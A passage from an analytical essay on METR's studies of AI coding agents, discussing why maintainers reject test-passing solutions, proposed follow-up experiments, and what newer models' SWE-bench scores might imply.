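Feedback is harder to separate from context, because reviewers' comments are one of the main ways newcomers learn a project's conventions. METR could test this by returning each solution its maintainers rejected to the agent twice, once with a general instruction to check its quality and once with the maintainer's comments. If the general instruction worked just as well, the agent already had the information it needed and hadn't used it. If only the comments helped, they must have contained something the agent didn't know or couldn't work out.

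It would also help to know how often maintainers would reject human contractors' first attempts at the SWE-bench Verified issues. If they also rejected half of those, the agents' rejections would look much more like the ordinary experience of outsiders. On METR's internal issues, three of the four contractor solutions were good enough to merge, so outsiders can evidently satisfy a maintainer given an hour or two, but four solutions are too few to establish a rate.

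METR's studies also used models that are now old. The newest in the March 2026 review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 18-issue test used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench. If maintainers still rejected half of the solutions that pass the tests, they would accept about 47% of its solutions, and only a reviewer could see nearly all of the remaining failures. They might reject far fewer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
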